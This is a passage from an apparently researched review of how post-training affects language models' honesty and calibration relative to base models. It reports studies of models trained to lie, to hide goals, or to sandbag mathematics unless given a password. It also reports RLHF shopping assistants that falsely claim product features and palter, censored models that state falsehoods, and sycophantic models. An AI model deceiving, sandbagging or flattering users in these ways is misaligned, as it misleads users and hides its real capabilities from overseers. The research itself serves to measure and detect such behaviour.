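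The test may also score a character's statement rather than the model's own. If the prompt tells a model to play a campaign staffer, a false reply could be a lie or just part of the role. Ren and colleagues wrote the examples so that the output could plausibly deceive someone, but they did not check for intent in each case. They later asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether its earlier reply had been honest, and its admissions agreed with the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time. A base model is harder to judge, because it can continue the staffer's side of a dialogue as it would continue a novel.

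Wang and colleagues at Anthropic define a lie as a statement that the model making it believes to be false. They don't require intent, so a statement can be a lie even when the user asked for a wrong answer. This definition suits detection because it covers exactly the false statements that someone could in principle catch using only the model itself. They built five settings in which models make false statements, three of them with models that they or others had specially trained to lie or conceal something.

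For each setting, the researchers needed evidence that the model knew its answers were wrong. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers multiple-choice questions correctly when they come without context, but incorrectly when the context implies that the user means harm. This is fairly good evidence of knowledge, because only the apparent purpose of the question has changed. The evidence is less clear in another setting, where the researchers trained a model to do mathematics at the level of a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the model may know that its solutions are wrong, be confused, or have different beliefs than it has with the password. When the researchers quoted the solutions back to it, still without the password, and asked whether they contained errors, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.87. In continuations of the conversation, it acknowledged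 that wrong solutions were wrong 77% of the time, but it also claimed that 40% of the correct ones contained errors.

Across the settings, asking a model to judge its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and the best method reached 0.88. So the models often had information that contradicted their output, even after being trained to lie. But the researchers were not always confident in their labels, although they had designed the settings to be clear. Someone comparing two ordinary models on ordinary questions will have weaker evidence about what information each model has.

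### Claims before and after preference training

*Machine Bullshit* comes closest of these studies to measuring drift, because Liang and colleagues measured both links before and after preference training. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined it as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who cares about the truth because he has to avoid it, someone who bullshits says whatever serves his purpose, and it may happen to be true.

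Their test places the model in an online shop with three products. A customer asks about a feature, such as the type of screen on a television, and only the assistant can see the product details. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 original scenarios, 3,600 in total, in which the cheapest product had the desired feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. The tester can change these facts, unlike the capital of Australia, so the experiment comes very close to testing Nozick's conditions directly.

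The models were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, each before and after RLHF. The RLHF versions came from *RLHS* (2025), which studied training on immediate feedback, where a customer rates the conversation before finding out whether the purchase was a good one. For Llama 3 8B, the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

| What the assistant could see | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
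|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After RLHF, the model claims the feature more reliably when the product has it, so it satisfies Nozick's fourth condition more often. But it also claims the feature in two thirds of the cases where the product lacks it, which violates the third condition. If every product in the test had the feature, these failures would be missed and RLHF would appear to have improved the model by ten points. The association between what the assistant could see and what it claimed, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way.

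To find out which link had weakened, the researchers compared the model's claims with its beliefs. They measured belief by asking about the feature as a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of the answer. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claimed were true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claimed were false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, q is the share of claims that were "true", and r is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is near 0 when claims depend closely on beliefs and near 1 when they hardly do. Because the formula uses the absolute value, a model that always states the opposite of what it believes also gets 0, so the sign of r is needed to distinguish it from a sincere model.

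RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), and the model made the extra claims especially when its belief in them was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became uncommitted to reporting the truth, more than confused about it. Of the two links, RLHF mainly weakened the one between belief and statement.

The index also depends on calibration, which is a weakness when comparing a model with its base model. Suppose a sincere model's beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it claims "true" whenever its belief exceeds 0.5. Then μ₁ is 0.75, μ₀ is 0.25, σ is 0.289 and q is 0.5, which gives r = 0.87 and an index of 0.13. If post-training pushes every belief to nearly 0 or nearly 1, the index falls to about 0, even though the model is no more sincere than before. Such overconfidence lowers the index, so it can't explain the rise that Liang and colleagues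 found, but it could hide part of a rise elsewhere. Their conclusion also relies on the RLHF model's own multiple-choice probabilities. If RLHF distorted those too, some of the apparent gap between belief and claim is measurement error.

The experiment is also narrow. It used two small models and a reward for pleasing shoppers immediately, whereas commercial developers train for many other goals as well. The paper calls the starting models "base" LLMs, but this may mean only that the RLHF run began from them. The figures therefore measure the effect of that run, which may not be the whole change since pretraining. The effect was much smaller outside the shopping setting. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four kinds of misleading language measured became 8 to 10 percentage points more common, compared with 27 to 58 points in the shopping setting. Even those counts are uncertain, because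 human raters agreed poorly about which replies belonged to which kind.

One of the four kinds is paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. After RLHF, its estimated harm to shoppers, measured on the study's scale of purchase quality, nearly doubled from 0.49 to 0.89, and it became the most harmful of the four. The Bullshit Index can't detect paltering because each claim matches the model's belief. MASK also misses it because it counts false statements, not omissions. A model could therefore mislead users more after an update and still pass both tests.

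### Knowledge the model keeps but doesn't state

Researchers had trained many of the models in these tests to behave badly. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead studied a case they had not created. Some openly available models from Chinese developers refuse, deflect or state falsehoods when asked about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they still have the information.

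GPT-5.2 generated questions on 12 censored topics, and the researchers selected 90 of the questions. They used an uncensored model to collect more than 1,500 facts that a full set of answers would contain, and another model checked those facts. In ten normal replies to each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave 26% of the facts. After the most effective intervention, it gave 73%. The intervention contained nothing about the censored topics, so the missing facts must already have been in the model.

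A test that scored only the normal replies would have recorded most of those facts as unknown, and someone comparing the model with its base might have concluded that post-training had erased them. The study included no base models, so it doesn't establish when the censorship arose or whether some knowledge was also lost. The percentages also don't describe Chinese models in general, because the researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B had answered especially badly.

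The censored models were also good at recognizing their own false answers. When the researchers showed a censored model its own answer, attributed it to another model, and asked whether it was accurate, the censored model judged it almost as well as an uncensored one did. But the wording of the question made a large difference. When they asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. A tester who used only the direct question would have concluded that the model didn't know its answers were false.

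### What changes inside the model

All of the evidence so far comes from a model's output, which post-training changes in many ways. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of base models with that of their post-trained versions. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each in three versions: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning only, and the fully post-trained one.

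They first looked for where the models store facts. They gave a model the statement "The city of Seattle is in France" and then copied in, one position and layer at a time, its internal activity from the true statement "The city of Paris is in France". If a copy moved the model's verdict from "FALSE" toward "TRUE", that location carried the relevant knowledge. Repeating this across many pairs produced a map of influential locations for each model. The maps for the base and fully post-trained Llama models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Copying activity from the base model into the post-trained one almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to have kept the old representations of facts and added new ones that the base model can't use.

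The researchers then looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. The activity at a given layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers averaged the points for true statements and the points for false statements, then took the difference between the two averages. This direction was very similar in all three versions. They also used it as a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the internal activity whether a statement is true. On the post-trained Llama model, a probe built from the base model's activity was between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than one built from the post-trained model's own, depending on the kind of statement.

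The refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, changed much more. The base model's direction had little in common with the post-trained model's. Adding the post-trained model's own direction to its activity made it refuse all of the harmless test requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. In the version with supervised fine-tuning only, adding the base model's direction still led to refusals of 85% of them.

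The change in confidence remains unexplained. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, units in the last layer that sharpen or flatten the output probabilities without changing their order, much as temperature does. If post-training makes a model overconfident, changes in these neurons could be responsible. But the base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar properties, so the researchers concluded that something else causes the change in confidence.

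These results, together with the shop experiment and the censored models, suggest that post-training often leaves a model's grasp of simple facts in place and changes how the model uses them. It is encouraging that such different methods agree, but the internal evidence comes from fairly small models judging short, unambiguous statements about things like cities and chemical elements. It doesn't guarantee that a model still distinguishes true from false on a contested medical claim, or after long reinforcement learning on mathematics.

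### What a probe can and can't show

A successful probe shows that a model's internal activity contains information that separates one labeled group of statements from another, but not that the model uses this information. Du and colleagues added the truth direction to the model's activity, which changed its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE". The base model's direction worked about as well in the post-trained models as their own directions did. These results are evidence that the direction affects the output, at least for this kind of question.

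It is also hard to be sure that the probe has found the labeled property. People supply the labels, and in a set of simple facts almost every true statement is also widely believed, often repeated and likely to appear in an encyclopedia. A probe could detect any of these properties instead of truth and score just as well. Testing this requires statements whose truth differs from what is widely believed or from what the model answers, such as common misconceptions or facts the model gets wrong. If the probe matches the truth labels where the model consistently answers otherwise, it isn't measuring what the model believes.

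Probes may also fail on new material. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku when it had been told to be honest or dishonest, then tested them on lies told in role play. The probes' AUROC was 0.70, whereas earlier researchers had reported 0.96 for the same test on a Llama model. Reading only the last token of each reply, and trying different layers and settings, raised it to 0.82. The probes also generalized poorly on a model with a hidden goal. Casademunt and colleagues had more success with a similar method. On one of their two models, probes trained on unrelated statements detected censored falsehoods nearly as well as asking the model did. A weak result from a single probe is therefore little evidence that the model lacks the information.

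A natural way to test for drift is to train a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the deployed one. Du and colleagues did this to see whether the representation survives post-training and to make post-trained models easier to steer, but did not propose it as a drift measure. If the probe stays accurate, the deployed model still represents the difference between true and false statements in roughly the same way. If accuracy falls, the next step is to train a new probe on the deployed model. Success with the new probe means the information is still there but is represented differently. If the new probe also fails, the model may have lost the information, or the probe may be too simple to find it.

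### Tests without an answer key

Many questions have no agreed answer, or won't have one for years. Testers can still check whether a model's beliefs about these questions behave as a truth-tracker's beliefs should.

One such check comes from probability theory. If a forecaster knew that she would be more confident tomorrow, she would already have a reason to be more confident today. Her expected future belief should therefore equal her present one:

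E[later belief | present belief] = present belief

If a model reasons rationally, its initial probability for a claim should not predict how that probability will change as it reasons. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a test of this property by He and colleagues (2025). The tester records a model's probability for each of many claims before and after it reasons, then tries to predict the change from the first probability alone. If claims that start at 0.7 end at 0.8 on average, and claims that start at 0.3 end at 0.2, the model's reasoning tends to strengthen its initial view, which is confirmation bias. According to the write-up, models with more of this bias did worse at forecasting events and reviewing academic papers.

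Passing the test is weak evidence, because a model whose beliefs never change passes perfectly. Noise can also mask the bias. If a first reading of 0.7 is too high by chance, the second will probably be lower, and this shift toward the average counteracts the pattern the test is meant to detect. Taking several readings of the first belief, and using some to group the claims and others to compute the change, would remove much of this problem.

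Another check, attributed in the write-up to Wen and colleagues (2025), is mutual predictability. For each question, a separate judge model reads the tested model's answers to all the other questions and assigns a probability to the answer the tested model gave to that one. A higher average probability means the answers fit together better. The check assumes that consistent sets of beliefs are more likely to be correct. This is plausible as a tendency, but a carefully worked-out conspiracy theory is also consistent, and if post-training biased a model strongly in one direction across a whole subject, its answers might become easier to predict.

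The write-up extends the method from yes-or-no questions to free text and finds that the scores correlate strongly with models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Pretrained models were the best judges, followed by models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, and then instruction-tuned chat models. Larger pretrained judges agreed better with the ratings than smaller ones, but for the other two kinds, larger judges agreed less well.

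The proposed explanation is that pretraining and reasoning training aim at truth, while instruction tuning aims at what people prefer. If that is right, it supports using a pretrained model as a reference. But LMArena ratings also record what people prefer, so if the explanation were right, one might expect chat models to match them best. A pretrained judge may just be better at predicting text, which it was trained to do and which this test requires. The finding is interesting for anyone who wants to use a base model as a judge, but it doesn't show that base models are closer to the truth.

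### Why one score isn't enough

The write-up tested whether these partial measures improve together by training models on one measure and scoring them on others. It covers seven ways of failing to seek the truth, including hiding confusion behind technical detail, repeating common wisdom, avoiding conclusions that might offend, confirmation bias and inconsistency, and it found usable measures for six. When models were scored on a different measure or subject from the one used in training, the training failed to help or did harm about half the time. Only two combinations showed significant transfer, both within the same subject. On forecasting questions, for example, training on real outcomes also made answers more consistent. Across different system prompts, accuracy at forecasting did not correlate with accuracy at academic review.

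The write-up describes itself as preliminary, and the failure to transfer may partly reflect the training methods. That failure also doesn't quite show that the measures are unrelated across ordinary models. Still, it is a good reason to distrust a single truth-tracking score, because an average over such measures could stay the same while a model became more consistent but also more eager to agree with its users.

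A comparison between a base model and its descendant should therefore report separately each model's accuracy under true and false suggestions, the share of questions on which it has a consistent belief, and the rate at which its statements contradict those beliefs. It should also report discrimination, because a model can keep to its beliefs under pressure without being able to tell which of them are wrong.

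## Whether a pretrained model is a fit reference

A tester can use a base model as a reference point to see whether post-training changed anything, as long as post-training started from that model. But using it as a standard to judge whether the change was harmful requires the base model to be good in its own right. The best-developed argument that base models are good concerns their calibration.

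### Why prediction should lead to calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by a group at Apple, offers an explanation of why a model trained only to predict text might be calibrated about the meaning of its answers. Only some steps of the argument have proofs.

Pretraining minimizes log loss, which is strictly proper, meaning that the expected loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose that on some questions a base model gives 70% of its probability to texts with one meaning, such as all the ways of saying "Paris", but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. A simple rule would lower the average loss on those questions by multiplying the probability of every text with the favored meaning by 0.643, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. This gives the favored meaning 60%. The loss rises by 0.154 when the favored meaning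 is right and falls by 0.288 when it is wrong, so it falls by an average of 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154 = 0.023 per question.

The researchers prove that a model's confidence in its favored meaning is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule of this kind can lower its average loss, even one that uses a different multiplier at each level of confidence. They also prove an approximate version, in which an average gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy means that some rule would lower the loss by at least 0.02 per question, but a gap of 0.01 guarantees a reduction of only 0.0002. Removing the last point or two of miscalibration would therefore do little to lower the pretraining loss.

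The next step is to assume that a well-trained base model has already made any improvement that was easy for it to learn. A theorem supports this for idealized training that finds the best network of a given size, but it doesn't prove it for real language models. The assumption is still plausible because developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point because they care mainly about accuracy. The researchers think this is why some image classifiers are badly overconfident.

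Whether a rule is easy to learn depends on the question. A model writes one token at a time, so it can make a "Paris" answer less likely only by changing its next-token probabilities, beginning with the first token. For each candidate token, let g be the probability that the finished answer will have the favored meaning if the model writes that token next. To apply the rule, the model has to multiply the token's old probability by

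1 + (0.643 − 1) × g

and then rescale. If the first token is "Paris", g is 1 and the multiplier is 0.643. For "Rome", g is 0 and the multiplier is 1. The word "The" leaves the answer open, so g is still 0.7 and the multiplier is 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" is less likely than before, "Rome" is more likely, and "The" is unchanged. The researchers prove that a small addition to the model could do this calculation if the model already had g. They don't prove that training would find it.

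The model therefore needs to predict, before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed over the possible meanings. It doesn't need to identify the right answer. The argument implies that the model should be calibrated where it can make this prediction, and the evidence for this overall conclusion is experimental.

Reinforcement learning and preference training don't minimize a proper score, so the argument for calibration doesn't apply to them, though a model may still be calibrated afterward. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes log loss, which is a proper score, so it should keep a model calibrated, at least on questions like those in its demonstrations.

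*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler argument of the same kind. If a model produces texts to which it gives more than some threshold probability more often than those texts occur in the training data, scaling down the probability of the whole set would lower the loss. This adjustment requires learning only one number, so it is easier to believe that pretraining finds it. The conclusion is also weaker, because it covers a single threshold and doesn't establish a low ECE.

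### What the experiments found

The Apple researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 billion and about 70 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions:

- TriviaQA, the trivia set
- SimpleQA, factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o
- GSM8K, school arithmetic problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics

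Each prompt included five solved examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 answers per question to measure confidence in the most common meaning. They measured calibration with smooth ECE, but fixed the width of the bell curve at 0.05 instead of letting the method choose it.

Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. The sentence results are more impressive because a model can word the same answer in many ways, and the probabilities of those wordings must add up to the right total for each meaning. Even models with under a billion parameters did well, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improves with size on multiple-choice questions with lettered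 options, so the effect of size seems to depend on how one measures confidence.

Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Most of these comparisons involve commercial post-training that mixes several methods. To separate the methods, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on demonstrations, and that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

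The argument predicts this result, since only DPO does not train on the proper score. But the comparison covers only one lineage, and the preference stage changed both the data and the objective, so the comparison can't show which change damaged calibration. The abstract of the conference version of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* claims more broadly that instruction-tuning procedures systematically break calibration. The demonstration-tuned Mistral model is evidence against applying that claim to all instruction tuning.

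The researchers also tested the self-prediction condition directly. They gave each of five Qwen2.5 base models a small trainable add-on and trained it to produce the model's own final answers straight from GSM8K questions. They did this for three answer styles, making 15 combinations of model and style. Models tended to be well calibrated when the add-on matched their answers closely, and were less well calibrated when it matched them badly, as it did for step-by-step answers and the smallest model's full-sentence answers. Because the add-on never sees the correct answers, this test can suggest, without an answer key, where a base model is calibrated.

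### When the base model reasons first

The argument fails when a model can't predict its own answer, and step-by-step reasoning is useful largely because it leads to answers the model could not have given immediately. The experiments confirm that base models were calibrated when they answered mathematics questions immediately but poorly calibrated when they reasoned first.

The models were usually underconfident. Suppose that 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 go wrong in different ways. The most common answer has a share of 60%, and if most questions look like this, it is right nearly every time. A model can therefore be almost perfectly accurate by majority vote and still have a large calibration error. Although 60% is too low for the majority answer, it is the correct confidence for a user who receives just one of the 50 answers, because that answer is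 right only 60% of the time.

Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the competition problems. If the base model is underconfident on a set of questions and the deployed model is calibrated, post-training has improved calibration there. A tester who assumed that the base model was better calibrated would wrongly conclude that calibration had worsened. Many current models reason before answering, so this exception applies to much of their use.

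### What post-training mixes in

A broader argument for using the base model is that its probabilities have a clear meaning. Pretraining has one objective, so the probability a base model gives a text estimates how often such a text follows such a beginning. Post-training adds other objectives, such as being helpful, avoiding harm and pleasing raters. If someone asks a chat model for a plausible news story from 2030, the result might extrapolate from real news, borrow from science fiction, or follow whatever pattern raters liked, and the reader can't tell which. On this view, post-training spoils the model as a statistical instrument even if it makes each answer more useful.

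One visible effect of post-training is a loss of variety. If raters slightly prefer one name for the heroine of a story, a model gains reward by using that name every time, and its stories start to resemble one another. The same narrowing could distort confidence scores based on how often sampled answers agree. When a model invents a source, fifty samples should contain many different inventions, which shows the tester that the model is guessing. If post-training has narrowed the model's output to one invented source, all fifty samples agree and the measured confidence is 100%.

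The argument is persuasive about aims, but a base model's probabilities are also hard to interpret. The model infers what kind of document it is continuing from the layout, the heading and even what the prompt leaves out, so its probabilities depend partly on clues the tester may not have noticed. No training text comes from 2030, so a base model asked for a story from that year might draw on science fiction too. The Apple experiments support the argument for short factual answers, but they provide little evidence about stories or forecasts, which often have no single right answer to score.

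### Calibrated to what people write

Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts text, so a base model learns how often people write something, which can differ from how often it is true. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models where the two differ. Its 817 questions, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories, are designed to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have a high probability under the distribution of the training text.

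The best model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoided falsehood on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. The 58% overstates how often the model gave a correct answer, because "No comment" counts as truthful. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

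Larger models predict text better, so they should repeat common falsehoods more often if those falsehoods come from the training text. But Lin and colleagues had thrown out questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the results on the rest might have reflected some quirk of that model. To check, they changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Rewording the original questions made little difference. Larger models also repeated falsehoods more often in a different family of models that had not been used to select questions.

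These scores are out of date, but the direction of later changes still matters. The RLHF version of GPT-4 did much better on this test than its base model, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and belief in conspiracy theories. A tester who treated the base model as the standard would count each of these corrections as damage.

One reply is that a base model needs only the right prompt, since it might continue a medical reference book more truthfully than a forum thread. Lin and colleagues offer some support for this, as different prompts changed GPT-3's truthfulness considerably. But the share of answers that were both true and informative did not change, so the prompts that raised truthfulness seem mostly to have produced more evasive answers.

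The Apple researchers reply that TruthfulQA lies outside their theory, which covers only questions whose answers resemble the training text. This is a fair defense of the theory but doesn't help a tester much. If eight in ten texts on the subject say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a base model that gives this answer a probability of 80% is perfectly calibrated to the text, but its probabilities don't show that the answer is false. The tester would have to know in advance which questions attract popular falsehoods.

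### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Cleaner training text would remove some imitative falsehoods, but a base model would still invent facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Under a calibration condition suited to text generators, a model must make up such facts at a rate close to the share of them that occur exactly once in the training data, even if the data contain no errors. When many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear at all, and a model can't work out a birthday it has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

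A base model can be perfectly calibrated and still write mostly false statements. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it might give each of the 365 dates the same probability. Its confidence in any date is then about 0.3%, which matches how often it is right, so almost every date it writes is false.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They point out that a system could avoid all such errors by answering from a fixed database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. But its mix of texts would then differ greatly from the training data, so it would be badly miscalibrated by their definition. A deployed model that declines to guess birthdays has improved by moving away from its base model.

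A model can be honest about its ignorance and still be well calibrated in the usual sense. Their definition of calibration concerns how often a model produces certain texts. A deployed model that declines to give birthdays it doesn't know can still be right nine times in ten on the answers to which it gives 90% confidence.

### Other questions and other formats

A base model that is calibrated on a whole test may not be calibrated on each part, because errors in different subjects can cancel. Suppose a test has equal numbers of trivia and law questions, and the model has 70% confidence in every answer but gets 80% of the trivia questions and 60% of the law questions right. A lawyer who relied on the overall result would trust its legal answers too much.

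The Apple theory covers only the distribution of text a model was trained on, and no model is trained only on trivia or school arithmetic. The researchers answer that pretraining text is so varied that a model may behave as if it had trained on each kind of question separately. If a model was underconfident on trivia and overconfident on law, and could tell the two apart, it could lower its loss by adjusting its confidence on each. A well-trained model should therefore have already learned to do so. The researchers show that a model is calibrated on several sets of questions exactly when no rule that adjusts its confidence separately for each set would lower its loss. In their experiments, single models were calibrated on several sets.

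The four sets are easy to tell apart, though, and every prompt came with five examples. Less familiar material may give worse results. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that changing one option to "none of the above" made a large base model's calibration much worse. A tester with questions about a company's internal documents, for example, should therefore check the base model's calibration on similar questions before relying on it.

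### Calibrated but uninformative

A base model that gives 60% confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, satisfies the Apple theorem. The theorem covers only rules that act on the model's confidence, and such rules can't separate answers that all have the same confidence. It therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can discriminate between right and wrong answers. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work on confidence in meanings for concentrating on discrimination and neglecting calibration. Choosing a base model as a standard only because it is calibrated would neglect discrimination instead.

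Pretraining does reward discrimination. Suppose the model learns to split those answers into two equal groups, one of which is right 80% of the time and the other 40%. If it adjusts its confidence to match, its average log loss on whether the favored answer is right falls from 0.673 to 0.587. This reduction of 0.086 per question is nearly four times the reduction from correcting its confidence from 70% to 60% in the earlier example. But the model can only achieve this if it has learned something that distinguishes the two groups. A small base model may have learned too little about a subject to do so, yet its calibration will still be excellent. Post-training could then improve discrimination while worsening calibration.

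### Judging the change

The base model can still serve as a reference point despite these objections. If it says that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and the deployed model denies this, the comparison correctly shows that the answer changed. Counting that change as harm would be a mistake, but an evaluator needs to know the right answer to see that.

A change in average confidence also doesn't show whether the deployed model is well calibrated. Suppose a tester puts 1,000 questions without known answers to both models, and average confidence rises from 0.60 in the base model to 0.85 in the deployed one. The tester can see that post-training had a large effect, but needs an answer key to tell whether the higher confidence is justified. If the deployed model is right 60% of the time, it has become overconfident by 25 points. If it learned enough in post-training to be right 85% of the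 time, its average confidence now matches its accuracy, and staying at 0.60 would have left it badly underconfident.

A well-calibrated base model can partly make up for a missing answer key. If it is calibrated on these questions, its average confidence of 0.60 means that about 60% of its answers should be right. The same answers from the deployed model are right equally often, so if the deployed model gives them with more confidence, it is probably overconfident. But the tester first needs evidence that the base model is calibrated on questions like these, which normally comes from similar questions with known answers. The reasoning also covers only the answers that the two models share. Where they differ, the base model's answer may be a popular falsehood or a guess about a fact missing from its training data.

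The self-prediction test might reduce the need for known answers, since it doesn't use any to indicate where a base model should be calibrated. The Apple researchers did not propose it for measuring drift, and 15 combinations from one model family on one set of arithmetic problems are too few to rely on.

If the tester has an answer key, they can judge the deployed model's calibration directly and don't need the base model as a standard. The base model still helps them find the cause of an error. GPT-4's calibration error after post-training would be just as much a fault whatever its base model had scored, but the base model's near-perfect calibration on the same questions shows that the error arose in post-training and that the model had been able to be better calibrated.

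## How to specify the baseline

A model's measured calibration error can depend heavily on how its confidence is measured. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports three figures for the same checkpoint on MMLU, the base version of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.06 when confidence is the probability of the answer letter, 0.02 with P(True), and 0.46 when the model has to state a percentage. GPT-4's ECE rose by only 0.067 in post-training, so a tester who accidentally used different confidence measures for two models could record an effect several times larger than the one they were looking for.

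The base model's calibration is undefined until the tester specifies the checkpoint, the prompt format, the worked examples in the prompt, the answer style, the sampling temperature, the questions and the confidence measure. Each of these can change the size of the measured drift, and the choice of checkpoint can also reverse its direction.

### Which checkpoint counts as the base model

Many developers now end pretraining with mid-training, a stage in which the model still predicts text, but from a smaller and better-chosen mixture. That mixture often contains the kind of data used in post-training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family, 5.0% of its 100-billion-token mid-training mixture is Flan, a collection of instructions and answers. Another 1.1% is demonstration data from the post-training of a different model, Tülu 3. More than 8% is synthetic reasoning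 text, including traces from models such as Gemini. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that Yi-Lightning's last pretraining stage also introduces some early adaptation to instructions.

A model trained this way is still a base model, and the Apple group's argument for calibration still applies, because the model has learned only by prediction. But it may already have some of the changes that a tester would attribute to post-training.

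*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open lineages (a lineage is the path from one base model to one released model). Each test starts with a short moral scenario, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark. The score is how much more likely the model is to abandon its verdict after the opinion than after the remark.

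For OLMo-3 7B, this score was 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage. It rose to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mixture, and was 0.54 in the finished base model. Post-training for the Instruct version then lowered it by at most about 0.15. The released Instruct model is therefore less likely to give way than the finished base model, but more likely to give way than the checkpoint from before mid-training.

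*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) reports a similar reversal in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The base model gave up a correct answer 65.9% of the time when the user argued against it. This rate fell to 24.5% after mid-training and rose to 53.4% after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore lowered the rate by 12.5 points if the baseline is the base model, but more than doubled it if the baseline is the mid-trained checkpoint.

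Not every model changes during mid-training. In Apertus v1 8B, Huang and Cai's score stayed low through pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 only with supervised fine-tuning. A tester can't know in advance which pattern a model follows, so it is safest to measure drift against both the released base model and the last checkpoint before instruction-like data entered the mixture. Very early checkpoints may not work as references, because some in Huang and Cai's study failed a simple comprehension check.

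The released base model may also be an average of several models. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on the OLMo models, the OLMo 2 7B base model averages the weights of three mid-training runs that saw the data in different orders, and the 13B and 32B versions each average four runs. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) averages three runs that used slightly different data. A checkpoint from one of these runs therefore differs from the released base model in more than the amount of training, and averaging could itself affect calibration. The specification should identify the exact file and state whether it is an average.

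Open model families with published intermediate checkpoints let testers find out which training stage caused a change. Yang and colleagues chose SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 because their developers released a checkpoint after every major stage, along with most of the training data, though Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data are not public. Tülu 3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the same base model, so testers can use them to compare two kinds of post-training.

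### The chat template

Users reach a deployed model through its chat template, while testers usually give a base model plain text, so comparing the two directly changes the format as well as the model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separates these effects using six open models. The researchers tested each base model on MMLU questions in plain text, and its post-trained version in both the same plain text and its chat template. They took confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters and computed ECE with ten equal-width bins.

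| Model | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
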